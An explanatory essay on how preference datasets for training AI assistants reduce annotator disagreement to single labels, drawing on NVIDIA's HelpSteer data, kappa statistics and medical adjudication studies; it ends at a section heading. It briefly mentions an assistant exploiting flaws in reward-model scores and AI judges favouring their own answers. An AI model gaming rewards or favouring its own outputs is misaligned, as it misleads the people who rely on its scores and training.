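# What adjudicated consensus labels leave out of human preference data

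## From several judgments to one preference label

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on human preference data. Each preference label in this data records which of two responses to the same prompt a person, called an annotator, judged better. Several annotators often judge the same pair, and they often disagree. Most training methods take one answer per pair, so the people who build datasets reduce the judgments to a single consensus label by a vote, a senior colleague's ruling, a discussion or a calculation. Medical researchers do something similar when experts disagree about a scan, and call it adjudication.

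In an invented example, a user writes: "My father is 81 and still drives. Last week he got lost on the way home. Should I take his keys?" Response A advises the user to leave him the keys for now, talk to him, ask his doctor about a driving assessment, and remember that he is an adult for whom the car may mean independence. Response B advises taking the keys today and arranging the assessment afterwards, because a man who gets lost on a familiar road could kill someone. Of ten annotators who read both, six prefer A because they think the father should have a say, and four prefer B because strangers on the road bear the risk without having a say.

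| Field in the dataset row | Before the builders settle the split | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt and responses | The question, Response A, Response B | The same |
| Judgments | A from annotators 1 to 6, B from annotators 7 to 10 | None |
| Reasons | Ten short notes | None |
| Result | None yet | Chosen: Response A. Rejected: Response B |

In one row of NVIDIA's public dataset *HelpSteer 3*, a user asks for a small encryption program in JavaScript. Annotators scored the two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Three people gave −1, −3 and −2, each with a sentence or two of reasons, and the row also includes an overall preference of −2. NVIDIA's loading script, *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025), uses only the sign of the overall score. A negative score makes the first response "chosen" and the second "rejected",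 so the script treats −1 and −3 the same, and it discards the individual scores and reasons. When the overall score is 0, the script enters the first response as both chosen and rejected and logs a warning. A model can learn nothing from such a row because the two responses are identical.

### How a label trains an assistant

Developers usually use labels to train an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, where people compared video clips one or two seconds long. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers, and the model learned to imitate them. Contractors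 then ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score. Finally, the assistant wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm shifted the assistant towards responses that scored well. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model kept the assistant from exploiting flaws in the scores.

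The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the scores to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here P is the probability that an annotator picks A over B, r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two responses, and exp is the exponential function. P depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.405 gives 60%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula assigns high probability to the recorded choices.

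If all ten votes from the driving case are kept, the best fit for that pair is a gap of 0.405, which reproduces the 60%. If only the consensus label is kept, a larger gap always fits better, so other examples or limits on training have to stop the gap from growing.

A predicted 60% is ambiguous. Christiano and colleagues had a single overseer in mind and assumed a 10% chance that this person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the difference is obvious. On that reading, the four votes for B are mistakes or signs that the call was close. But a population in which four people in ten care more about other road users would produce the same number. The formula can't distinguish these cases because it gives each response a single score, regardless of who is judging.

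Discarding the split between judgments is a choice about data that the mathematics does not require. In the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, each record held a distribution over two clips. They put half the weight on each clip if the overseer called them equally good, and left the pair out if the overseer could not compare them. The same format could record a split between judgments with weights such as 0.6 and 0.4.

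### How the disagreement disappears

Asking only one person to judge each comparison is the cheapest way to avoid recording disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues did this for most of their comparisons because of the cost, although they knew that their contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) find in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* that when several people judge the same item, the most common policy across machine learning is to remove the disagreement, most often by majority vote, which is the fastest and cheapest method.

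A majority vote produces the label A whether annotators favour A by six to four or by ten to nothing. The counting rule can also affect the label. *SIPO* (2025), a paper on models that generate images, describes a two-stage vote meant to reduce the influence of outlying judgments. Twelve annotators in three groups of four judge every pair, each group takes a majority vote, and the three group results go to a second vote. If two groups favour A by three to one and the third favours B by four to nothing, A wins by two groups to one, even though the twelve annotators are split six to six.

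A senior adjudicator may break the tie instead, or overrule the vote. In the driving case, this person might well side with the four, and the final row would record B as preferred with no sign that most annotators had chosen A. Dataset builders who use an adjudicator tend to send only the contested pairs, so one person's leanings decide the rows on which annotators disagreed.

In discussion to consensus, the annotators talk until they settle on one answer, sometimes with a further vote at the end. An annotator may switch because someone pointed out a sentence they had missed, or may just give in, and the dataset row doesn't show which happened.

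Averaging needs scores instead of bare choices, and it can reverse a majority vote. Suppose the six who prefer A do so slightly and score −1, while the four who prefer B do so strongly and score 3. The mean is 0.6, which rounds to 1, a slight preference for B. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset in which annotators scored each response separately from 0 to 4. Wang and colleagues had a different concern, that the mean could match nobody's opinion. Their slides give the example of five scores, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, whose mean is 0.8. They kept the three scores closest together, here three zeros, and ignored the rest.

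*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the dataset with the JavaScript row, extends this rule to direct comparisons. Three to five people judge each pair, and the builders average the three scores that agree most and round the result. If five people split three to two, as in the driving case, with scores of −2, −2, −1, 2 and 2, the rule keeps the first three and gives −2. The row then omits the two dissenting scores and shows only three annotators who agree.

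A further rule removes any pair whose three retained scores span more than 2 points. Annotators cannot enter 0, so if a remaining pair has scores in opposite directions, those scores must be a mix of −1 and 1. Their mean is a third of a point from zero and rounds to 0, and Wang and colleagues leave rows with a 0 out of reward-model training. Their reward models therefore never train on a pair where the retained annotators disagreed about which response was better.

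HelpSteer2 also dropped disputed items altogether. Three annotators scored each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. The builders kept the three closest scores and removed the pair if those still differed by more than 2 points, as with scores of 1, 2 and 4. This step removed about 10% of the samples. Across all stages of checking, the builders and their vendor excluded roughly half of the annotations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can differ because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", not only because they misunderstood the task, and describe the 2-point limit as a balance between keeping data and removing noise. The original release of about 10,000 pairs thus left out the pairs with high disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, later published the individual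 annotations with the builders' help, and their version has about 12,000 pairs.

The 2025 dataset's builders made the same kind of cut because, they said, a wide spread suggests that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something important. If annotators missed something, somebody could fix the label, but a subjective task has no single label to fix. Deletion treats both cases alike, and in the driving case it would leave the assistant with no guidance.

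Builders can also prevent disagreement by selecting and training annotators to agree. OpenAI's team chose its roughly 40 contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a trial task, and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. The screening may not have made the contractors more uniform, since a separate group who had skipped it agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more than the screened group. NVIDIA's vendor removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the rest.

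Instructions have a similar effect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) told annotators to focus on the substance of a response. When a language model classified their written reasons, only 5.9% mentioned style. The paper attributes this to the instructions, which may have changed what annotators preferred or only what they thought they should write down.

### Four situations behind the same split

A count of six to four does not reveal why the annotators split, and the right response depends on why.

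Some of the votes may be annotator errors. If someone picks A after skimming past the sentence about getting lost, but would switch on seeing it, a second look corrects the error.

The task may instead be ambiguous. The user does not say why the father got lost. One annotator assumes a closed road and a confusing detour, another assumes failing memory, and each judgment may be right under its own assumption. To resolve the disagreement, the user would have to supply the missing fact or the builders would have to tell annotators what to assume, because more careful reading would not help.

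In a value difference, two annotators imagine the same man and the same risk but disagree because one gives more weight to his independence and the other to the safety of strangers. Neither has made a mistake that needs correcting. The ten annotators above were first described as disagreeing in this way, and this is the kind of disagreement that a vote, a ruling or an average turns into one label without resolving.

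Some annotators have no preference. Both responses lead to a driving assessment, and someone who finds them equally good may click A because it comes first. HelpSteer3's scale has no option for "equal", so two indifferent annotators can choose −1 and 1 and appear to disagree slightly, when a tie would describe their views correctly.

Real items mix these. For the JavaScript task, NVIDIA also collected written feedback on each response. The user wanted the letters of each word reversed and "the first letter of each word" inserted between them. One annotator marked the first response down for using the first letter of the reversed word. Another correctly pointed out that the request could mean the first letter of either the original or the reversed word. A third complained that the program neither reversed the words nor enforced the 20-word limit, but the code plainly does both. The feedback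 on this one response therefore included both a difference of interpretation and a mistake, which a reader could not distinguish from the scores alone.

Cabitza and colleagues object to treating every minority vote as a mistake. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the disagreement in two preference datasets to taste and unclear prompts, and a smaller part to errors.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

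Raw agreement flatters annotators, because two people who guess will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs, each picks A half the time, and they agree on 70. By chance they would agree on 50, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.4. Now suppose A nearly always comes from a stronger model, each annotator picks it 90 times, and they agree on 84 pairs. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so kappa falls to 0.11 even though the annotators agree more often. By the same formula, the 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors would be a kappa of about 0.45 if they picked each side equally often.

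For scores on a scale, NVIDIA uses a weighted kappa that penalizes disagreements by the square of their distance, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. For helpfulness in HelpSteer2, this kappa began at 0.465 and rose to 0.706 after NVIDIA clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest scores. Dropping the pairs that were still in dispute then raised it to 0.791 without changing any judgments. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for the 2025 dataset and list the removal of outliers and disputed samples among the causes.

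Using the annotations that HelpSteer2 originally left out, Zhang and colleagues measure agreement at 0.389. They compute this on the difference between the two responses' scores, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.791. Even so, a kappa computed after filtering is a poor guide to how much annotators agreed before it.

### Human labels beside AI feedback and written rules

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of preference data. Some builders use an AI judge, a language model that picks or scores responses in place of a person. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point to two 2023 datasets that used GPT-4 this way, and object that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers. They argue that human feedback still matters where nobody can check a response against a right answer, such as when judging whether a story is engaging. They also note, as indirect evidence, that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI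 were still hiring human specialists to annotate data in 2025, despite having the strongest models.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) lists "preference selection" among the jobs that paid workers do, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its short passage on these workers gives neither the number of labels nor a rule for settling disputes between workers.

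OpenAI also has a written standard, the Model Spec. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target for training and evaluation, with no single method for teaching all of it. OpenAI accepts that models often face questions with no single morally correct answer that everyone can agree on, and it takes public feedback on the rules. Anyone inside the company can propose a change, and a broad group of staff approves the final text. OpenAI reports that real consensus is often possible once people write the tradeoffs down precisely. A written rule could settle the question of the father's keys before any annotator saw it. The disagreement would then be among the people drafting the rule, who would also have to produce a single text.

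## When settling a disagreement corrects an error

Clinical trials provide the best argument for settling disagreements. A trial of a drug for ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the colon, may depend on whether doctors see ulcers in a video of each patient's bowel. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, work out what happens when doctors misread some of the videos without knowing who received the drug:

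difference found = true difference × (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

If the drug truly makes a difference of 20 percentage points and both error rates are 15%, the trial will on average show a difference of only 14 points. These errors make an effective drug look weaker than it is, so a trial may miss a benefit it could otherwise have detected.

### Three readers with independent errors

Suppose each reader wrongly reports disease in 10% of healthy patients, and one reader's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong:

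3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

Suppose three readers each choose between two labels, err independently 10% of the time, and settle disagreements by majority vote. The majority is wrong when at least two readers err. Each of the three possible pairs errs while the third reader is right with a probability of 0.009, and all three err with a probability of 0.001. The vote therefore lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, although no individual reader has improved.

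Trials can get the same result with less work by calling the third reader only when the first two disagree. The first two are both wrong in 1% of cases. They disagree in 18%, and the third reader gets a tenth of those wrong, which adds errors in another 1.8% of all cases. A better adjudicator can reduce the 1.8% but not the 1%, because the adjudicator never sees cases on which the first two agree. In the same way, when a senior colleague reviews only the pairs that annotators disagree on, the annotators' unanimous mistakes go uncorrected.

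Some trials reduce the specialists' work further by showing them only the cases that a local doctor thinks are positive. Kahan and colleagues advise against this. If local doctors miss 10% of real cases and specialists miss 5%, the combination misses 14.5%, because the specialists never see the cases local doctors miss and then miss 5% of the rest. It makes little sense to trust local doctors to rule disease out but not to rule it in. A dataset would have the same weakness if senior staff checked only the responses that annotators had flagged as harmful.

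### Errors that readers share

The fall to 2.8% depends on the errors being independent. If three readers always make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 10%. Most real panels are somewhere in between. In the model of correlated votes that Kahan and colleagues use for their simulations, a correlation of 0.1 gives an error rate of 4.7%, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 8.8%.

They also simulated whole trials in which readers made mistakes 20% of the time. With a correlation of 0.1, going from one reader to three raised the chance of detecting the drug's effect from 40.1% to 55.9%. With a correlation of 0.9, the chance rose only from 39.6% to 39.7%.

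Kahan and colleagues conclude that trials will rarely benefit much from more than three readers, because published correlations between readers tend to exceed 0.5. This step is weaker than the arithmetic before it. The published figures measure how often readers agree, which includes the cases where they are both right. If two readers err independently on 10% of cases, and half the patients are ill, they will agree 82% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.64. Checking whether their errors are correlated requires knowing the right answers.

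Researchers sometimes know which of two AI responses is more accurate because they planted the errors themselves. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses to 100 factual prompts and added one to three errors, such as a wrong date or name, to one response in each pair. Three annotators compared the responses and, when they did not call a tie, picked the more accurate one 76.83% of the time on average. A majority vote would raise this to about 86% if their mistakes were independent, but it would not help where all three overlooked the same altered date.

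There are reasons to expect annotators to overlook the same things. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and compared the errors that crowdworkers reported with their own careful check of 300 examples. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. A confident tone that misleads one annotator is likely to mislead others. Length may work similarly. *JudgmentBench* (2026) has annotators compare outputs of known quality, and estimates that about 66% of their above-chance preference for the better output is associated with its being longer. Some of that may be a real preference for fuller answers, but length is still a shared influence on the votes.

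AI judges seem to have this problem badly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of c:

effective number of independent judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

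The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli again found the panel equivalent to about two independent judges on a task that required choosing the better of two AI responses.

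In this experiment, an answer counts as right if it matches the majority of 100 people who labelled the same pair of sentences. Kohli deliberately included pairs that heavily divided those people. Some of the answers scored as shared errors among the models may therefore be reasonable readings that a large minority of people also had.

Looking up the facts can correct a mistake that voters share, while adding more votes does little. A simple GPT-4o judge picked the more accurate response in 63% of the pairs with planted errors, and in 81% after Findeis and colleagues gave it a fact-checking tool that searches the web.

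### What three retina specialists corrected

Adjudicators can do more than cast a deciding vote, because one reader can point out something that two others missed. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues at Google examined this in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017). Three retina specialists looked for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in 1,958 retinal photographs from about 1,000 people. Each specialist first worked alone, grading the disease in each photograph as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The three then reviewed every photograph on which they had disagreed, partly in live sessions, until they settled on one grade. Three ophthalmologists outside the panel graded the same photographs.

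| Who graded | Share of moderate or worse cases found |
| --- | --- |
| Each retina specialist alone | 74.4% to 82.1% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% |
| Each ophthalmologist alone | 74.9% to 76.4% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% |

Voting helped both groups, and adjudication helped more. After adjudication, the specialists graded 210 photographs as showing moderate or worse retinopathy. Their initial majority vote had identified 185 of these, but had graded 22 of the other 25 as having no retinopathy. Adjudication changed the majority grade for 113 of the 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to grade, and the new grade was more severe for 97 of them.

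A retina specialist then examined the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the adjudicated grade, and recorded a likely reason for each. The most common reason, at 36%, was that the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. Another 20% involved artifacts, such as a speck of dust on the lens that resembles a lesion. In 16%, the disagreement was over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a hemorrhage, a distinction that can by itself determine whether the grade is mild or moderate.

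A missed microaneurysm is a clear case of reader error. A doctor who overlooked the bulge would presumably change the grade on seeing it. A vote may not be enough to correct errors caused by the artifacts, because the same dust spot appears in many photographs and people who take it for a lesion will do so repeatedly.

The three specialists, though, were scored against adjudicated answers they had produced themselves, so their figures need some care. Their 88.1% is how often their first majority matched their own later decision. Photographs on which all three agreed at the start were never reviewed, so if all three missed a lesion, their answer was still scored as correct. The ophthalmologists had no part in setting the answers, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to them. A retina specialist also judged why the ophthalmologists had departed from the retina specialists.

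The journal version, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), nevertheless concludes that "Adjudication reduces the errors in DR grading". The list of causes makes this very plausible for missed lesions. Measuring the size of the reduction would require an independent test, such as a more detailed scan or a later check of the patient's eyesight.

Krause and colleagues also used a small set of adjudicated grades to choose the settings of a grading algorithm. The set covered 3,737 further photographs, about 0.22% of the number used for training. The finished algorithm performed roughly as well as an individual specialist. They had also changed the image resolution and the network design, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the adjudicated grades.

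### Consensus checked against later cancers

In breast screening, unlike in the retina study, radiologists' decisions can be checked later, because a cancer they dismissed may appear. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women in Norway's screening programme. Two radiologists score each mammogram independently. If either sees anything suspicious, they discuss whether to recall the woman for tests, and consult a third radiologist if they can't agree.

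Screening found 3,024 cancers. In 697 of them (23%), only one of the two radiologists had seen anything suspicious. Recalling women only when both were suspicious would have missed those 697 cancers at that visit. This is strong evidence for taking a lone dissenter seriously.

The radiologists also dismissed 30,242 examinations after discussion. Of these women, 117 were diagnosed with cancer within two years and before their next screening, and the next screening found cancer in another 277. Most dismissals were therefore sound, and some of these tumours may not have been visible earlier. But the odds of a cancer between screenings were 2.4 times as high after a dismissal as after two normal readings, so the initial suspicion was informative even when the consensus overruled it. A dataset that recorded only the final decision, "no recall", would not distinguish these two groups of women.

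*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) compared several ways of reading 106,093 mammograms in the Netherlands. A single radiologist would have found 63.9% of the cancers, and two radiologists who discussed their disagreements would have found 68.6%. Referring every woman whom either radiologist had flagged would have found 68.8%, with 25 more referrals. Nearly all of the gain in detection thus came from adding the second radiologist. Discussion spared a few women unnecessary tests, but in one case it overruled a radiologist who had flagged what turned out to be cancer.

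### Choosing a convention

Some of the disagreements the retina panel settled involved no mistake. The official definitions left gaps, such as whether a photograph with numerous hemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. The three specialists agreed on sharper boundaries within the official ones, and many of their disagreements then disappeared. They told Krause and colleagues that they had worked more precisely than doctors usually do in practice. Another careful panel might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere.

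The rule for macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, is an even clearer case. An ordinary photograph does not show the swelling directly, so the specialists looked for hard exudates, fatty deposits that leak from damaged vessels. The protocol's limit for referral was one disc diameter from the centre, but some specialists referred any patient with a deposit within two. A disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. During adjudication the panel reassessed these photographs under the protocol's rule.

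However, the adjudicators applied the two-diameter rule to the separate set of photographs that Krause and colleagues used to choose the algorithm's settings. A patient with a deposit at 1.5 disc diameters therefore counts as needing referral in one dataset but not in the other, even though both labels are adjudicated and nobody misread the photograph.

Such a rule is still useful, because patients should not get different care depending on who reads their photographs, and because a written distance can be compared with patients' later eyesight. But the rule produces agreement by fixing what the label means, so high agreement afterwards is little evidence that the definition is a good one.

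*Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (Domalpally, Trane and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of grading eye photographs at a centre that grades them for clinical trials. Experienced readers graded 129 eyes by majority rule, by two readers with a senior adjudicator, and by a single reader, then repeated each procedure in full to test whether it gave the same grades. All three were consistent, with a weighted kappa above 0.8. Majority rule was the most consistent, but it left 11% of the images without a grade, against 1.5% for the other two. Domalpally and colleagues had good practical reasons to recommend the adjudicator as the gold standard, though neither the kappas nor the missing grades measure which procedure came closest to the true state of the eyes.

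### Where readers set the threshold

Two readers can see exactly the same thing and still give different answers because they disagree about which mistake is worse. Suppose a reader refers a patient whenever the expected harm of missing disease is greater than the expected harm of a false alarm. The reader should then refer whenever

probability of disease > F / (F + M)

where F is the harm of a false alarm and M is the harm of a missed case. Someone who considers a missed case nine times as bad will refer at any probability above 10%. Someone who considers it four times as bad will wait for 20%. Given a photograph that both think has a 15% chance of showing disease, the first refers the patient and the second does not.

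*Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* (Goatman, Charnley and colleagues, 2011) reports differences of this kind among people whose job is to settle disputes. The researchers tested grading software on 8,271 screening visits in South London, where staff take two overlapping views, or fields, of each eye. The software and the staff disagreed about whether to refer 32 eyes. The researchers mixed images of these eyes with images of 48 others and sent them to 25 graders from 16 English screening programmes. Eleven of the graders worked at "arbitration level", which means they rule on other graders' disagreements.

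Even these eleven graders varied widely. Some caught more of the disease but raised more false alarms than others. Goatman and colleagues needed a single answer, so they counted an eye as needing referral if at least eight of the eleven thought so, and as not needing it if three or fewer did. They left out the four of the 32 disputed eyes that fell in between. By this standard, the software had wrongly passed 16 eyes, and the eleven graders had been unanimous on only six of those.

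Skill and difficult photographs must explain part of this variation, and the study doesn't measure how much each grader minded a missed case. But trading one kind of error for the other is what we would expect from graders with different thresholds. Replacing an arbitrator may therefore change a programme's policy on false alarms without anyone deciding to change it. At an earlier stage of the same study, two arbitrators reviewed visits on which the software and the staff disagreed about whether there was any disease. They found disease in 326 visits that staff had passed as healthy, and cleared only 48 that staff had marked as diseased. Goatman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the arbitrators were more inclined to see disease than the routine staff were, although the software had partly determined which visits they reviewed.

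The driving case has the same structure. Two annotators may both think there is a 15% chance that the father will cause a serious accident before his assessment. One thinks that risk justifies taking his keys and the other doesn't, and showing them the prompt again won't resolve the disagreement.

### The same arithmetic applied to values

The calculation that reduces 10% to 2.8% assumes that each patient has a true outcome, even if nobody knows it, and Kahan and colleagues state this openly. Under that assumption, a minority vote is probably a mistake, and a procedure that removes it works as intended. The calculation doesn't test the assumption, and it would give the same result if the minority votes were not mistakes.

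*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with nuanced caveats. Call the direct answer A. If dataset builders draw three annotators at random for each pair, the probability that the majority picks A is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

With five annotators it is 0.683, and with 101 it is about 0.98. The table below gives the share of labels that go against the majority view when each annotator has a 10% chance of error, and when 30% or 40% of people sincerely hold the other view.

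| Annotators per pair | 10% error | 30% minority view | 40% minority view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 21.6% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 16.3% | 31.7% |
| 101 | Practically 0% | Less than 0.01% | About 2% |

In the error column, more annotators bring the labels closer to the truth. This is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a large enough majority is almost certainly right. In the other two columns, more annotators move the labels further from the population. Builders who pay for extra votes to improve quality get both effects, and they can't tell from the votes alone how much of each they got.

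The cheapest method, having one randomly chosen person judge each pair, preserves the most information. About 40% of the labels on pairs of this kind will favour the answer with caveats. No single row shows any disagreement, but the dataset as a whole has the right proportions, along with all of the errors.

An adjudicator can affect the labels more than the vote does. Suppose 30% of people hold a minority view and two randomly chosen annotators judge each pair. Both hold the minority view on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the pairs. They differ on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, and an adjudicator decides those.

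- If the adjudicator holds the majority view, the minority view survives only where both annotators held it, on 9% of the labels.
- If the builders draw a new adjudicator at random for each disputed pair, it survives on 9% + 0.3 × 42%, or 21.6%, the same as with a vote of three.
- If the adjudicator holds the minority view, it ends up on 9% + 42%, or 51%.

The annotators and their judgments are the same in all three cases, but the choice of one person changes the minority view's share of the labels from less than a tenth to slightly more than half.

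These figures assume that people apply their views consistently and that the builders draw annotators from the whole population. Real annotators are less consistent, and builders often recruit people partly for their agreement with one another, in which case the minority may be well below 30% even before adjudication.

In medicine, there is good reason to let a senior person decide, because senior people are supposed to make fewer errors and later evidence can sometimes confirm that they do. An experienced adjudicator of AI responses should likewise be better at spotting a false claim or an overlooked instruction. It is much less clear why experience would entitle someone to decide how to weigh an old man's independence against the safety of strangers.

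### Separating mistakes from views that people keep

Some splits come from error rather than a difference in values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, list three conditions under which disagreement is mostly random error and combining votes recovers the signal. Annotators must understand the question in the same way, they must have stable views about it, and the interface must record those views without distorting them. Adjudication makes sense when these conditions hold. Ghafouri and colleagues think they hold for many comparisons, particularly when one response is plainly better.

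The votes alone don't show whether the conditions hold. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of labels for hateful and offensive posts, acknowledges that three votes per post cannot separate misreadings from real differences in people's standards. Sorting the pairs by type gives a little more information. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on building large preference datasets, divided human-checked pairs into objective and potentially controversial ones, then had a human-guided AI system relabel them. The new labels matched the original human labels on 87% of the objective pairs and 77% of the controversial ones. But a mismatch on a controversial pair could still be an error in either the new label or the original.

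A more direct method is to ask the annotators again. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Annotators could give more than one label and wrote a reason for each. At least a month later, they read everyone's reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and marked whether each reason made sense for its label. They didn't have to agree with each other. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if the annotators who had given it no longer accepted any of their reasons for it.

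In one item, a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" according to the first sentence, and preprints can cost as much as $5 according to the second. Two annotators answered "neither", because a lowest price does not rule out a higher one. Another answered "contradiction" but later rejected their own reason for that answer, although two colleagues thought the reason made sense. A vote among the colleagues would have kept a judgment that the annotator who made it no longer held.

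On a second look, the annotators stood by 88.6% of their reasons. Agreement, on a measure similar to kappa, rose from 0.35 to 0.50, and the average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50. The review removed many errors, but much disagreement remained even among people who had read one another's reasons. The sentence pairs came from a collection already known for mixed labels, so less disagreement would probably remain on ordinary items. Reading other people's reasons may also have led some annotators to abandon defensible views.

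The procedure would carry over to the driving case with little change, although nobody in this experiment was choosing between AI responses. An annotator who had skimmed past the sentence about getting lost could withdraw a vote for A, while annotators who had read it and still thought the father should have a say could keep theirs.

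## How committees reach agreement and which disputes remain

A committee usually has to settle on one label, whereas the annotators for *VariErr NLI* could each keep their own after reviewing one another's reasons. Committee members judge alone, identify their disagreements and exchange reasons until everyone agrees, time runs out or someone makes the final decision. Hospitals often use a less structured version of this process. Kämmer (2017) describes emergency-room doctors who either talk until they reach an informal consensus or pass the decision to someone such as the most senior physician.

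Suppose the ten annotators in the driving case met, and one of the four who preferred B switched to A. A colleague may have pointed out that A also recommends a driving assessment, or the group may have decided that "better" means better for the father. The annotator may also have deferred to a former nurse or wanted the meeting to end. Experiments on diagnosis have tested some of these influences, while others are only plausible.

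### What moves a panel towards one answer

Exchanging evidence can make a group more accurate. Gaissmaier (2015) reports that medical students made fewer diagnostic errors in teams than alone, and not only because each team adopted its better member's answer. *Cicero* (2019) tested crowdworkers on relation extraction, the task of deciding whether a text states a particular fact about, for example, a person and a place. Live argument raised their accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 in earlier systems that showed workers only general justifications.

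In another experiment on diagnosis, however, groups that talked together were no more accurate than the pooled answers of people who had worked separately, and groups of six did no better than groups of three.

A group may gain little from talking if it mostly discusses what everyone already knows. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing groups*, asked three-person teams of physicians to diagnose two hypothetical patients. The researchers gave some facts to all three physicians and divided the rest among them. The teams were more likely to discuss the shared facts and raised them earlier, although teams diagnose more accurately when they bring up the unshared ones. In the driving case, perhaps only one annotator knows how long a driving assessment takes to arrange, and the others benefit only if that person mentions it.

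A panel can also reach agreement by deciding what its labels mean. In the study by Krause and colleagues, for example, retina specialists defined the boundaries between grades more precisely.

Deferring to rank can make a group less accurate. Blanchard, Herzog and Kämmer (2024) found in *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy* that a group's most common diagnosis was substantially more accurate than that of its most senior member. This compares two ways to choose an answer, so it doesn't show how often people defer to rank. Deference to confidence is also plausible. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers overlooked errors in assertive AI answers, but reading an assertive text is different from arguing with a confident colleague.

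There is direct experimental evidence that the order in which people give their views affects their judgments. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Potential dangers of first diagnoses* describes a study in which pathologists interpreted skin biopsies, sometimes after seeing another doctor's opinion. They were more likely to give a more severe diagnosis if the first opinion was more severe, and a milder one if it was milder. This was true even of pathologists who had said beforehand that first opinions did not influence them at all. Some changed diagnoses they had previously got right. The pathologists read the first opinion rather than hearing it in a meeting, but whoever speaks first in a meeting probably has a similar effect.

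### Thirty-six sleep experts

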